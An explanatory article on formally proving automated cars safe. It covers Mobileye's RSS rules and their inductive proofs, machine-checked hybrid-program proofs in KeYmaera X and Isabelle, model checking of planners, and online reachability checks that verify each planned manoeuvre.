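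The fifth rule applies when another road user fails to respond properly. The automated car predicts that the other road user will keep braking or accelerating as it is now. If an evasive manoeuvre would then avoid the crash without breaking the car's duties to anyone else, the car must make it. On its website, Mobileye gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane, even across lane markings, if this doesn't cause another collision.

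### The proof by induction

The safe-distance formula covers one episode of braking. To cover a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide it into episodes and use induction. For a rear car following a front car, the proof goes as follows:

1. Before the rear car first sets off, it can't have hit anyone from behind. It may set off only if the situation is not dangerous.
2. Take any later moment at which the situation is not dangerous. If it never becomes dangerous again, no crash follows, because the cars must be at an unsafe distance before they can touch.
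3. Otherwise there is a first moment at which it becomes dangerous. The gap has only just fallen to the safe distance, so a rear car that begins its proper response now has enough room, even in the worst case.
4. This episode ends when the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits until the situation is no longer dangerous. Either way the cars are back at step 2.

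The inductive invariant is that the rear car is either at a safe distance or carrying out a proper response that it began at a safe distance. Hasuo uses almost the same condition to define when a vehicle complies with a whole list of RSS rules, and proves that a vehicle that complies at every moment doesn't collide.

The safe distance depends on both cars' speeds and the response time, unlike "distance above zero". If the front car stops instantly, the safe distance is the one given by the earlier condition for stopping before a wall, plus an allowance for delay. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proof by hand, and researchers have since produced machine-checked versions.

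### Handling each neighbour separately

A real car has many neighbours, and checking every combination of what they could do takes a lot of computation. If each of ten neighbours had three options, there would be 59,049 combinations. RSS avoids this by comparing the car with one neighbour at a time, which the paper calls a star-shape calculation.

The car can satisfy the limits for several neighbours at once because each neighbour only sets an upper limit on its acceleration, so obeying the strictest limit satisfies the rest. Suppose the car must brake at 5 m/s² or more because of the vehicle ahead, must brake at 3 m/s² or more because of a van merging from the right, and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² given the position of a third vehicle. Braking at 5 m/s² satisfies all three limits.

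A small change to the rules would break the inductive proof, which relies on considering vehicles in pairs. Suppose RSS also required a car to speed up a little when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. A car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Resolving this conflict would require considering all the vehicles together.

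In RSS as written, the car must brake for the vehicle ahead, and the driver behind is responsible for not hitting the car. The car's only duty to that driver is to brake no harder than b_max. It can do this and still brake at b_min or more, because b_min is less than b_max.

The same concern shaped the rules for places without lanes, such as car parks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues insist that the proper response must not depend on the other vehicle's position. If the response were "move away from the other car", a car between two others could receive contradictory instructions. Braking along its current path works regardless of which vehicles are nearby.

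### If everyone complies

The inductive proof applies to every pair of cars, so if all road users respond properly, no two of them collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia". For an individual car, it means that whenever a car that always complies is in a crash, somebody else must have broken the rules. The original claim and its replacement can be set side by side:

- Never crash: in every drive, the car never collides.
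- Never cause a crash: in every drive, if the car collides, some other road user has failed to respond properly.

Every drive that satisfies "never crash" also satisfies "never cause a crash", but a drive in which the boxed-in car gets crushed satisfies only the latter. Adopting the weaker rule is equivalent to keeping "never crash" and restricting the environment model to drives in which all other road users respond properly. The weaker rule is still an always-hold rule, because a log in which the car crashes even though every other road user has responded properly up to that point violates it, whatever happens afterwards.

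Part of the claim is true by definition. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it did not comply with the proper response, so a car that always complies can't be responsible, whatever that response is. If the proper response were to sound the horn, a car that always did so would never "cause" a crash either. The utopia result gives the definition some substance, since nobody could prove it for the horn rule. But it doesn't show that a court or a bystander would assign blame the same way.

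Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* tries to fill this gap. It starts from 37 situations that lead to crashes, listed by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which together represent about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. It leaves out those with a single road user, such as loss of control or hitting a stationary object. For the rest, it works out who is at fault under RSS and argues that a human would agree. In the simplest group, a car runs into a slower or braking car ahead, and the rear car is at fault because it didn't brake as the proper response requires.

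Blame under RSS is less obvious in some crashes. If a car pulls out of a side road when an approaching car still has room to stop, and the approaching car hits it, only the approaching car can be to blame under RSS. Mobileye admits that people would often put some of the blame on the car that pulled out. It argues that an automated car is never blameless under RSS when a human would blame it, because on the main road such a car always gives way when it has to. That argument doesn't cover an automated car that pulls out of the side road itself, relies on others to brake and gets hit.

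The theorem also covers only decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the hardware and software work as designed, and they treat sensing errors separately, with a target probability rather than an absolute guarantee. Hasuo adds that it is unrealistic to expect RSS to end accidents, because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not follow the rules.

### Pedestrians

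RSS treats pedestrians much like cars, but with different numbers and routes. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and someone standing in the road could set off in any direction. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that person could move 0.25 metres while speeding up and another 0.25 metres while stopping. The car must therefore be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from where the person is standing.

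The 2017 paper and Mobileye's later document both give a distance of roughly 15 metres for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h. This seems to be a mistake, because the calculation that gives 50 centimetres for a standing pedestrian gives about 5 metres for a running one. The result is 15 metres only if the braking term is not divided by twice the braking rate. With either figure, the rule is that a car entering the pedestrian's path from further away than that distance is not responsible if she fails to stop and runs into it.

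At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light and the car a green one, the car has priority and may assume that she will stay on the pavement. It must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop, but if she steps out later and the car hits her, it is not responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive past at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". Since a car could kill someone without breaking the rule, "never causes a crash" is much weaker here than "never crashes".

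### Hidden road users

A car can't respond to something its sensors can't yet detect. The most cautious policy would assume that every hidden spot contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed. Under this policy, the car could never join a main road at a junction with a building on the corner, because a hidden car could always be coming fast enough to make the manoeuvre a reckless cut-in. RSS therefore assumes that hidden vehicles keep within a speed limit that depends on priority and the road layout.

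Mobileye considers a harder case, in which a child runs out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The front camera first detects her when the moving car is 0.3 metres short of her path, but even at 1 m/s the car needs more than 0.4 metres to stop. To guarantee stopping in time, it would have to stay below 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. Mobileye says this applies even to a car passing 5 metres from the parked cars, but that figure relies on the doubtful 15 metres. With the corrected distance, the problem remains for cars passing closer than about 5 metres, as most do on a residential street.

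Mobileye solves this by weakening the rule again. Provided the car was not already driving unreasonably fast, it is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it meets two conditions. First, it must not accelerate after she becomes visible, and must brake once its response time is over. Second, its average speed between her appearance and the collision must be lower than hers, which means it must travel less far than she does. If a child has run 3 metres when she is hit, the car must have moved less than 3 metres since she appeared. A car doing 30 km/h covers 4.2 metres in a response time of half a second, so it would be at fault. The rule still requires cars to drive slowly past places where children might run out, though not at a crawl.

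Vehicles can hide other vehicles too. Suppose an automated car is following another on a motorway, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary one. To guard against this, the automated car would always have to stay a full stopping distance behind, which is 45 metres at 30 m/s even with strong braking of 10 m/s². Motorway traffic often runs closer than that. RSS lets the automated car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of them. If the assumption is wrong, the automated car may hit the stationary one without being responsible. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is not clear that anyone can blame that driver.

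They nevertheless prove that no collisions occur if everyone, including hidden road users, complies. The proof is another induction, this time on the distance between two road users. Two road users 10 centimetres apart must be able to see each other. If two that are further apart can't, there must be a third between them that is closer to each of them than they are to each other, and that behaves properly towards both. The two hidden from each other must then also be behaving as if they could see each other. As printed, this argument assumes that the obstruction is always another road user, so it doesn't directly cover the building on the corner.

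### Reaching a goal as well

A car can comply with RSS without ever moving. Hasuo and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extended the rules to guarantee that the car also reaches its goal. In their main example, a car has to pull over and stop at a given point on the hard shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that the original rules are necessary here but not sufficient, because a car could keep a safe distance from everyone and still drive past its stopping point if it never found a chance to change lanes.

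The extension uses a logic whose basic statements have the form {A} α {B} : S. This means that if condition A is true when the car starts manoeuvre α, then the manoeuvre finishes, B is true at the end and S is true throughout. For pulling over, S is the condition that there is no collision, and B is the condition that the car has stopped in the right place. Keeping S true throughout is a safety property, while finishing with B true is a liveness property.

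Hasuo and colleagues split the manoeuvre into stages, such as moving to the second lane and then to the shoulder, and work backwards from the goal. If the car will enter the shoulder at 10 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², it must get there at least 10 metres before the stopping point. This requirement becomes a goal for the previous stage, which has its own starting condition. Working back to the first stage gives a condition that the car can check before it starts to pull over.

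*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that each driving situation needs its own rule and proof. There are a great many situations, and Hasuo accepts that the work might seem endless, but argues that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection of rules can only grow. Meanwhile, the guarantee does not apply in situations that no rule covers.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. If communication with those computers added a tenth of a second to the response time, the 29.35 metres in the example above would increase to 32.3 metres.

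### The IEEE 2846 standard

A proof of this kind depends on its assumptions about other people, and Mobileye wanted industry and regulators to agree on those assumptions. According to Mobileye, a 2019 Chinese industry standard bases its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response directly on RSS. The main international effort, IEEE 2846-2022, is more neutral. The engineering association IEEE issued it in April 2022, and it sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers of safety models must consider (IEEE, 2022). RSS is one such model, but the standard doesn't require its use.

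The IEEE working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A developer can therefore follow it and still build a car that fails to detect a lorry. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose values for the assumptions in a given setting and how to check them.

IEEE 2846-2022 remains in force. In a May status report, IEEE (2026) said that an amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and the group planned to issue the formal version that summer. The report lists eight companies as active voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

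## Proofs made before the car drives

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved their theorems about RSS by hand. Readers can overlook a mistake in a hand proof, and a theorem about the rules doesn't show that the program in the car follows them. Some researchers therefore describe the controller, the car's motion and the safety rule in one formal language, and have a computer check every step of the proof while engineers are still designing the system. André Platzer and his colleagues, who developed KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, take this approach. Others use general-purpose proof assistants or model checkers.

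The main argument for proof over testing is that a proof covers every run of the model, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. A proof can also leave the top speed or the braking power as a variable, so one proof holds for every value. If a manufacturer later fits better brakes, it can put the new value into the existing theorem.

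A company installs the same controller in every car of a series, so a design error affects all of them. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) argue in *Adaptive Cruise Control* that introducing such a system before anyone has established its reliability might do more harm than good.

These proofs don't settle whether a real car is safe. According to Mitsch and colleagues, a proof reduces that question to whether the model fits the vehicle and its surroundings, which cannot be proved. But checking a written list of assumptions takes much less work than checking every possible drive.

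### Programs that include physics

Platzer's group writes its models as hybrid programs, which mix ordinary program statements with differential equations. Take a car at distance x from a wall, with speed v. It can brake at b or accelerate at A, and its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. As a hybrid program, this is:

car = ((a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0)); t := 0; {x′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0, t ≤ T})∗

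The symbols have these meanings:

- a := −b sets the acceleration to full braking.
- ∪ offers a choice between options.
- ?safe is a test. A run continues past it only if the condition "safe" is true.
- The part in braces is the physics. The distance shrinks at rate v, the speed changes at rate a, and a clock t counts up. The motion can last any length of time up to T, provided the speed doesn't become negative.
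- The star repeats everything any number of times.

The program lists the choices a controller may make without specifying which one it will make. A proof about the program therefore covers a controller that always brakes, one that accelerates whenever it can, and everything in between. Braking requires no test, so the controller always has at least one option. The third option lets a stopped car stay where it is.

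Differential dynamic logic, the language for stating claims about hybrid programs, has a box operator. [α]P means that P is true after every run of α. This sounds weaker than "always", since it mentions only the ends of runs. But the loop can end after any number of rounds and the motion can end at any instant within a round, so every moment of every drive is the end of some run. The safety rule for the car is:

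v ≥ 0 and v² ≤ 2bx → [car] x ≥ 0

The formula means that a car that starts with enough room to stop never goes through the wall. To prove such a formula, KeYmaera X reduces it to claims about smaller parts of the program. For instance, it splits a claim about [α ∪ β] into one claim about α and another about β. The loop needs an inductive invariant, and the last claims left to prove are arithmetic on real numbers.

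### A controller that decides every T seconds

The test called "safe" is the condition for the stop-sign controller from Quesel and colleagues' tutorial:

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) ≤ x

The left-hand side of the test is the distance the car travels if it accelerates for the whole T seconds and then brakes to a stop. While accelerating, it covers Tv + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. Its stopping distance is then (v + AT)²/(2b), which multiplies out to v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Tv + AT²/2). Adding the distance it has already covered gives the left-hand side. With the same numbers as before (v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s), the car covers 2.01 metres, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs 40.80 metres to stop, which adds up to the earlier figure of 42.8 metres.

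The invariant is again v² ≤ 2bx, and each of the three options preserves it:

- If the car brakes, the earlier wall argument applies.
- If the car accelerates, the test guarantees that the invariant holds after T seconds. At any earlier instant the car has covered less ground and is moving more slowly, so it has room to spare.
- If the car stands still, nothing changes.

Any sequence of these options therefore preserves the invariant too. Suppose the car starts 50 metres from the wall and accelerates whenever the test permits:

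| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance the test requires (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 50.00 | 42.81 | accelerate |
| 0.1 | 20.2 | 47.99 | 43.65 | accelerate |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 45.96 | 44.49 | accelerate |
| 0.3 | 20.6 | 43.91 | 45.33 | brake |

The car needs 42.44 metres to stop from 20.6 m/s. It has 43.91 metres left, so it stops about 1.5 metres from the wall. A controller that compared only these two distances would have accelerated once more. A tenth of a second later, the car would have had 41.84 metres left but needed 43.26 to stop, and it would have hit the wall at almost 4 m/s.

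Mitsch and colleagues started from the dynamic window algorithm, a robot navigation method from 1997. They note that its definition of an acceptable speed neglects reaction time, and their proof showed how much extra margin the robot needs.

### Obstacles that move

Mitsch and colleagues verified a robot that drives along curves among obstacles. The obstacles can turn and change speed abruptly, and their only limit is a top speed. Since an obstacle can run into a robot that is standing still, the team proved passive safety, which means the robot never touches anything while it is moving.

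The robot now needs extra room equal to the distance an obstacle can cover at speed V before the robot stops. In the example above, stopping takes up to 4.14 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 2 m/s adds 8.3 metres to the 42.8, but an oncoming car at 20 m/s adds 82.8, for a total of about 126 metres. On an ordinary two-lane road, a car would keep having to brake for oncoming traffic, because the model lets any oncoming driver swerve towards it at any moment. This weak assumption makes the theorem very general but of little use on a road. Mitsch and colleagues describe the result as suitable for indoor navigation at reasonable speeds.

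They also proved a variant in which the robot leaves obstacles enough room to brake too, so that it doesn't stop somewhere that makes a crash unavoidable. In another, the robot is responsible only for the area its sensors cover, so it doesn't have to stop just because somebody is close behind. Other variants allow for bounded errors in measuring position and speed, and for brakes that deliver less than the controller commands. If the position could be wrong by half a metre, for example, the safe distance grows by half a metre. They also proved two liveness properties, namely that the robot can reach a waypoint and that it can get through an intersection.

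The human effort looks surprisingly small:

| What the proof shows | Lines of guidance from the user | Steps the prover carried out | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never hits a fixed obstacle | 12 | 30,355 | 89 |
| It never touches a moving obstacle while driving | 12 | 51,956 | 268 |
| It also leaves obstacles room to stop | 45 | 68,620 | 407 |
| It is responsible only for the area it can observe | 15 | 173,989 | 1,006 |
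| It can pass an intersection | 234 | 61,878 | 182 |

The line counts don't reflect most of the thinking, though, because someone first had to find the invariants, which Mitsch and colleagues call the most important insight in all the proofs.

### Any number of cars

A motorway adds a different difficulty, because the number of cars is unknown and keeps changing. Loos and colleagues started with a proof for two cars in one lane, extended it to a whole lane, then let cars join and leave the lane, and finally combined many lanes.

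For two cars, the invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and, braking at b, would stop behind the point where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as it can, at B. The follower's stopping point can't move forwards while it brakes at b or harder. Whatever the leader does within its limits, its stopping point can't move backwards. The follower must pass the same test as the car approaching the wall before doing anything except brake, with the leader's shortest braking distance added to the room available. Rearranged, this test gives the RSS safe distance, which Loos and colleagues published six years before RSS.

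The invariant keeps reaction delays in a long line of cars from adding up to a crash near the back. If each car can stop behind the place where the car ahead would stop, it can also stop behind every car farther ahead.

Lane changes are riskier. Loos and colleagues let a car enter a lane only where it already has a safe distance in front and leaves one behind, so no other car has to react. If merging instead relied on the car ahead speeding up and the car behind slowing down, a car with others merging in front of it and behind it at the same time would be asked to do both. A car that leaves a lane only makes the gaps larger.

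The theorem covers any number of cars and lanes, but KeYmaera checked only the two-car proof. The paper's appendix gives derivations for the other three stages. The theorem applies only if every car runs a controller that obeys the test, receives accurate data in time and correctly identifies the car directly ahead. It therefore doesn't cover traffic in which even one human driver follows too closely. The model also assumes that lanes are straight, cars have no length and acceleration takes effect instantly.

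In *Safe Intersections*, Loos and Platzer applied the stopping condition to a traffic light. The light may turn from yellow to red only if the approaching car has already passed it or could still stop, even after accelerating for one reaction time without noticing the yellow. With one car and one light, the proof took 4,142 steps, 9 of them manual. With two crossing lanes and one car in each, the proof that the first car never runs a red light took 178,539 steps, 443 of them manual.

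This model assumes that the traffic light receives each car's position and speed, information that ordinary traffic lights don't get. It treats each car as a point, so it counts a car as having left the junction when the back half of a real car would still be in it. It also requires a car to start braking for a red light even if the light is miles ahead, which is safe but impractical.

### RSS and traffic law

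Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X to prove the RSS rules for two cars in one lane, whether they drive in the same direction or toward each other. They also proved that the safe distance is the smallest possible, meaning that with any shorter gap the cars can collide even if the rear car responds properly. Their proofs do not cover sideways movement, including lane changes.

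The safe-distance formula printed in their paper lacks a factor of ρ² in the acceleration term, apparently a misprint. With the numbers used earlier for RSS, the printed version gives 30.1 metres instead of 29.35, so it can't be the smallest safe distance. A prover checks the formula in its input file, so anyone who relies on the proof needs to read the theorem there.

In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used Isabelle, a proof assistant in which people write proofs in almost any branch of mathematics and a small trusted core checks them. They corrected and generalised the original hand proof of the "utopia" result, and found variants that are just as safe with shorter distances. They openly state their assumptions. Every car knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of all the others, never mistakes a pedestrian for a car, and stays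 in its lane. Nothing except the chosen acceleration affects its motion. All drivers follow the same strategy, so the proof doesn't cover a road with even one reckless driver.

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, started from the law instead. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but doesn't say how much that is. Rizaldi and colleagues worked it out in Isabelle by asking where the rear car would stop:

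- If it stops before the place where the front car began to brake, there is no collision.
- If it stops at or beyond the place where the front car stops, there is one.
- If it stops in between, the cars may or may not touch on the way, and the answer depends on their speeds and braking.

The third case includes the earlier example of two cars that both need 25 metres to stop but can still collide while braking. When the rear car is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner, Rizaldi and colleagues require a gap of more than (difference in speeds)²/(2 × difference in braking). Those two cars differ by 10 m/s in speed and 6 m/s² in braking, so the gap must exceed 100/12, or about 8.3 metres.

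They turned this analysis into a checker and proved that it approves a distance exactly when the cars would not collide. The formula has seven variables and seemed too complex for the automatic procedure they considered, so they did the reasoning by hand. The two main steps of the third case took about 80 and 130 lines.

The checker assumes that an automated car reacts instantly and that both cars' braking rates are known. At 20 m/s, a car would travel 10 metres during a half-second delay, and the formula doesn't include that distance.

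### Model checking planners

Much of the software above the controller makes choices that depend little on differential equations. A behaviour planner, for example, decides whether to keep the lane, change lanes or stop. Because the planner has only a few options, a model checker can often verify it without a human-written proof. The checker starts from every initial state and follows every possible step until it reaches a state that breaks the rule or finds no new states.

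If a planner checks that the next lane is empty, signals for a second and then moves over, a model checker would soon report a run in which another car enters the lane during that second. The engineers could add a second check just before the move and run the tool again. This makes model checking useful during development, when the planner changes every week and engineers don't want to write a new proof each time.

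The number of states is the main obstacle. Suppose a planner has four manoeuvres, and each neighbouring car can be in any of 50 combinations of position and speed. With three neighbours there are 500,000 states, but with six there are 62.5 billion. Engineers keep the number down by using coarse positions and time steps, as Gu and colleagues did in their collision-avoidance work, but then they have to show that the coarse model doesn't miss anything.

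Verifying a platoon, or convoy of automated vehicles, calls for a combination of methods. Checking the program that makes one vehicle's decisions doesn't scale to the whole convoy, and a model of the whole convoy leaves out how each vehicle decides. Engineers can use a separate technique for each part to verify the decision-making code as well as the model, though the result depends on the two parts being consistent with each other.

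### From the model to the software

Modern driving software is usually too complicated to prove correct as a whole. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, a paper from the Swedish company Zenseact and Chalmers University of Technology, avoids this problem by splitting the software into two controllers. The nominal controller, which can be any algorithm, requests an acceleration, and a much simpler safety controller passes on a safe value. The model represents the request as an arbitrary number within limits, so the proof of the safety controller still holds if the nominal controller changes.

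The work also shows how proofs help during design. It compares five versions of the controller, and the proofs revealed dangerous edge cases caused by small changes in the decision logic. Each proof also required explicit assumptions, which helped to define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to drive. For a domain such as "up to 100 km/h in Gothenburg during daytime", a proof also requires an assumption about how hard the car can brake there. The proof assumes that the component that works out where the car must stop is correct, so if that component overlooks a lorry, the safety controller will use the wrong stopping point.

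A computer cannot run a hybrid program that leaves many choices open. Strauss and Mitsch use refinement to connect such a program to one that can run. One program refines another if every state it can reach is also reachable by the other, so if the permissive program never reaches a crash, neither does its refinement. They proved that a controller with fixed choices refines part of their RSS model, and gave rules that translate such controllers into Python while preserving the safety proof.

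The translation assumes that a computer's rounded numbers behave like real numbers. The rounding errors are tiny compared with any sensor's errors, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Rizaldi and colleagues avoided this problem in one version of their checker by calculating with exact fractions. The Python code is also meant for simulation, so the proof doesn't extend to the software in a production car.

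Proofs need updating when the prover changes, as the redone Autoware proof showed, and when the vehicle changes. Loos and colleagues planned for changes to the vehicle, so if an engineer changes how individual cars brake or accelerate, only the two-car proof needs redoing. The results for lanes and motorways still follow from it.

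## Checking every planned manoeuvre on the road

To prove a controller safe at the design stage, engineers have to describe every kind of situation the car will meet. Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and their colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) doubt that anyone can do this for traffic. They want the car to verify each plan just before driving it, using the actual positions and speeds of the road users around it.

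In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff used 63 numbers, such as positions, speeds and lane widths, to describe a scene with ten other road users and five lanes. If each number can take only 20 values, there are 20^63, or about 10^82, possible scenes, which is too many to test. One theorem can cover infinitely many scenes, but each kind of driving situation needs its own theorem. Althoff and Dolan (2014) also point out, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, that theorem provers need human guidance, which nobody can give during a manoeuvre.

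Verifying one actual scene for the next few seconds is a much smaller task. The car's computer calculates reachable sets for the car and everyone nearby, and tests whether they overlap. The check assumes that other people obey traffic law, so it guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. Althoff and Dolan published this version of the rule three years before RSS.

### One planning cycle

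The car's ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point. A separate safety layer sits between the planner and the controller and does the following:

1. It calculates every position that other road users could legally reach.
2. It calculates the area that the car itself could cover if it follows the plan imperfectly.
3. It tests whether the two overlap at any time.
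4. It accepts the plan only if there is no overlap and the plan ends with a verified stop.
5. Otherwise the car keeps to the last plan that passed, including the stop at its end.

The first step, set-based prediction, produces a set of possible positions instead of one likely path. If a vehicle is limited only by its maximum acceleration, a, then after t seconds it must be within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity, however it steers and brakes. With a = 8 m/s², the value that Pek and colleagues use for vehicles, this distance is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three.

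Circles of that size soon cover the whole road, so the safety layer trims them using traffic law. Pek and colleagues assume that vehicles don't reverse, don't accelerate beyond a set speed and don't enter lanes meant for the opposite direction. If a vehicle breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that vehicle.

Calculating the effect of all the limits together would take too long, so Althoff and Dolan use two simpler models, each of which allows some movements that the limits rule out. One gives the furthest points a vehicle could reach forwards and backwards along its lane, ignoring its sideways motion, and the other gives the furthest points to the left and right. The real vehicle must be where the two sets overlap. This area is smaller than either set but is still an over-approximation of where the vehicle could be.

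The trimming can leave positions that no law-abiding driver could reach. For example, if a car is behind a slow lorry where overtaking is illegal, cutting away the oncoming lane still leaves the road ahead of the lorry, which the car could reach only by overtaking. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a way to keep only the positions that a vehicle can reach without ever breaking the law, and tries it on a road with a no-passing sign.

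Althoff and Dolan calculate the car's own area as a reachable set, using a model of the car and its steering controller with limits on sensor noise and on disturbances such as wind and rough tarmac. They reject the simplest option, a fixed margin around the planned path, because the right margin depends on the manoeuvre. In an emergency swerve a car can stray more than a metre from its path, but even a smaller margin would stop it from creeping through a narrow gap between parked cars.

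Pek and colleagues verify only the first part of the planner's trajectory, together with a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from it and takes the car to a safe state. The full trajectory may extend far into the future and rely on the assumption that everyone else keeps a constant speed. Since the check takes time, a new plan has to branch off from the old one at a point the car won't reach before the result is ready.

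### An example in one lane

Suppose an automated car 4.5 metres long is following a van 5 metres long, both at 10 m/s. The front of the car is at 0 metres and the back of the van is at 15 metres, give or take half a metre. The car plans to continue for one second and then brake at 5 m/s² until it stops, and it can stay within half a metre of that plan. The van can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the software assumes the van won't reverse.

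| Time (s) | Car could occupy (m) | Van could occupy (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 to 0.5 | 14.5 to 20.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 to 10.5 | 20.5 to 31.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 to 18.0 | 20.75 to 44.5 |
| 3 | 15.0 to 20.5 | 20.75 to 59.5 |

The van's interval runs from where its back bumper would be if it braked as hard as it could to where its front bumper would be if it accelerated the whole time. The two intervals never overlap, although by the end they are only 25 centimetres apart. After three seconds the car has stopped, and the van won't reverse, so the intervals can't overlap later either, and the safety layer accepts the plan.

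If the van starts a metre closer, the near end of its interval at three seconds is 19.75 metres, while the car's interval still reaches 20.5 metres. The two intervals overlap from about 2.5 seconds onwards, so the safety layer rejects the plan, even though the van may well not brake.

With only one lane, this amounts to the RSS safe distance, here 13.75 metres, plus a metre for the two errors, so 15 metres is enough and 14 is not. Calculating with sets lets the same program check a swerve or a bend without a separate formula for each. A real program also tests short stretches of time instead of instants, so that it can't miss an overlap between two rows of the table. Althoff and Dolan use stretches of a hundredth of a second.

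*Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) calculates position ranges like these for two or three braking cars at the design stage, and requires the ranges to stay 2 metres apart. When they don't, the tool calculates an upper limit on the collision speed, which shows how severe the crash could be, as a check that only accepts or rejects a plan can't. In one case with two cars at 30 m/s, a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the limit was 17.5 m/s.

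### How a few seconds become "always"

Each check covers only a few seconds, but induction over planning cycles extends the guarantee to the whole drive:

- Before it sets off, the car is standing in a safe place, so it already has a verified stop.
- Suppose it has a verified stop at the start of a cycle. If the safety layer accepts a new plan, that plan ends with a verified stop of its own. If not, the car still has the old one, which remains safe because the earlier prediction included everything that the others could legally have done since.

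The car therefore has a verified stop in every cycle. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same argument and states its two assumptions, that the car starts in a safe state and that the reachable sets are exact or over-approximations. If a predicted set is too small even once, the stop verified earlier may no longer be safe, and the induction fails at that cycle.

As with Zenseact's safety controller, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the main planner works, so Pek and colleagues expect a company could change its planner without certifying it again. Their prototype modules have only a few thousand lines of code each, which is small enough for a model checker to verify. The car stores its last fail-safe trajectory in a separate memory in case the main computer breaks down. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a similar check to verify driving decisions made by a large language model.

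The induction also needs a safe final state, one in which the car will be safe for all later time. For Althoff and Dolan this means standing still in a safe location. The oncoming lane wouldn't qualify during an overtaking manoeuvre, even if it were empty. Harold Thimbleby, an academic commenting on the group's later work in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, objected that a stationary car isn't always safe, for instance on a British motorway. Few passengers would call a car stopped in a motorway lane safe, but it can satisfy the formal rule because law-abiding drivers behind will brake in time.

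On a motorway, the trajectory could instead end with the car following another vehicle at a safe distance, because the two-car proof by Loos and colleagues covers all later times. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Pek and Althoff proposed in 2018 that the car calculate sets of lasting safe states as it drives. They under-approximate these sets, so a calculated set may leave out some safe states but contains no unsafe ones. Any trajectory that ends inside it is therefore acceptable.

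### Tests in a Cadillac, in simulation and on model cars

Althoff and Dolan tried their method on a Cadillac SRX at a former steelworks in Pittsburgh. The car changed lanes and back at 7.5 m/s, as if to pass an obstacle. It did this 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle and the other vehicles existed only in software, so that a failure couldn't cause a real crash.

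When an oncoming vehicle started 110 to 120 metres away, its predicted positions never overlapped with the car's, and the manoeuvre passed the check. When it started 85 to 95 metres away, the manoeuvre failed, and the car had to keep to an earlier plan to stop behind the obstacle. Once the traffic cleared, a new plan to pass the obstacle could succeed.

The calculation for a 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds on a laptop. This is fast enough for a planned lane change, but Althoff and Dolan estimated that a car would need an answer within about 0.1 seconds if a child stepped into the road. They suggested storing verified emergency manoeuvres in the car. Heß, Althoff and Sattel similarly calculated reachable sets in advance for short pieces of driving that a planner can join together.

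The Cadillac test is good evidence that a car can run the calculation, but weaker evidence that the model's limits were right. Althoff and Dolan set the limits on sensor error in position and heading at three standard deviations, so about 3 readings in 1,000 would fall outside them if the errors are normally distributed. They left the task of establishing the limits on disturbances through extensive driving to future work.

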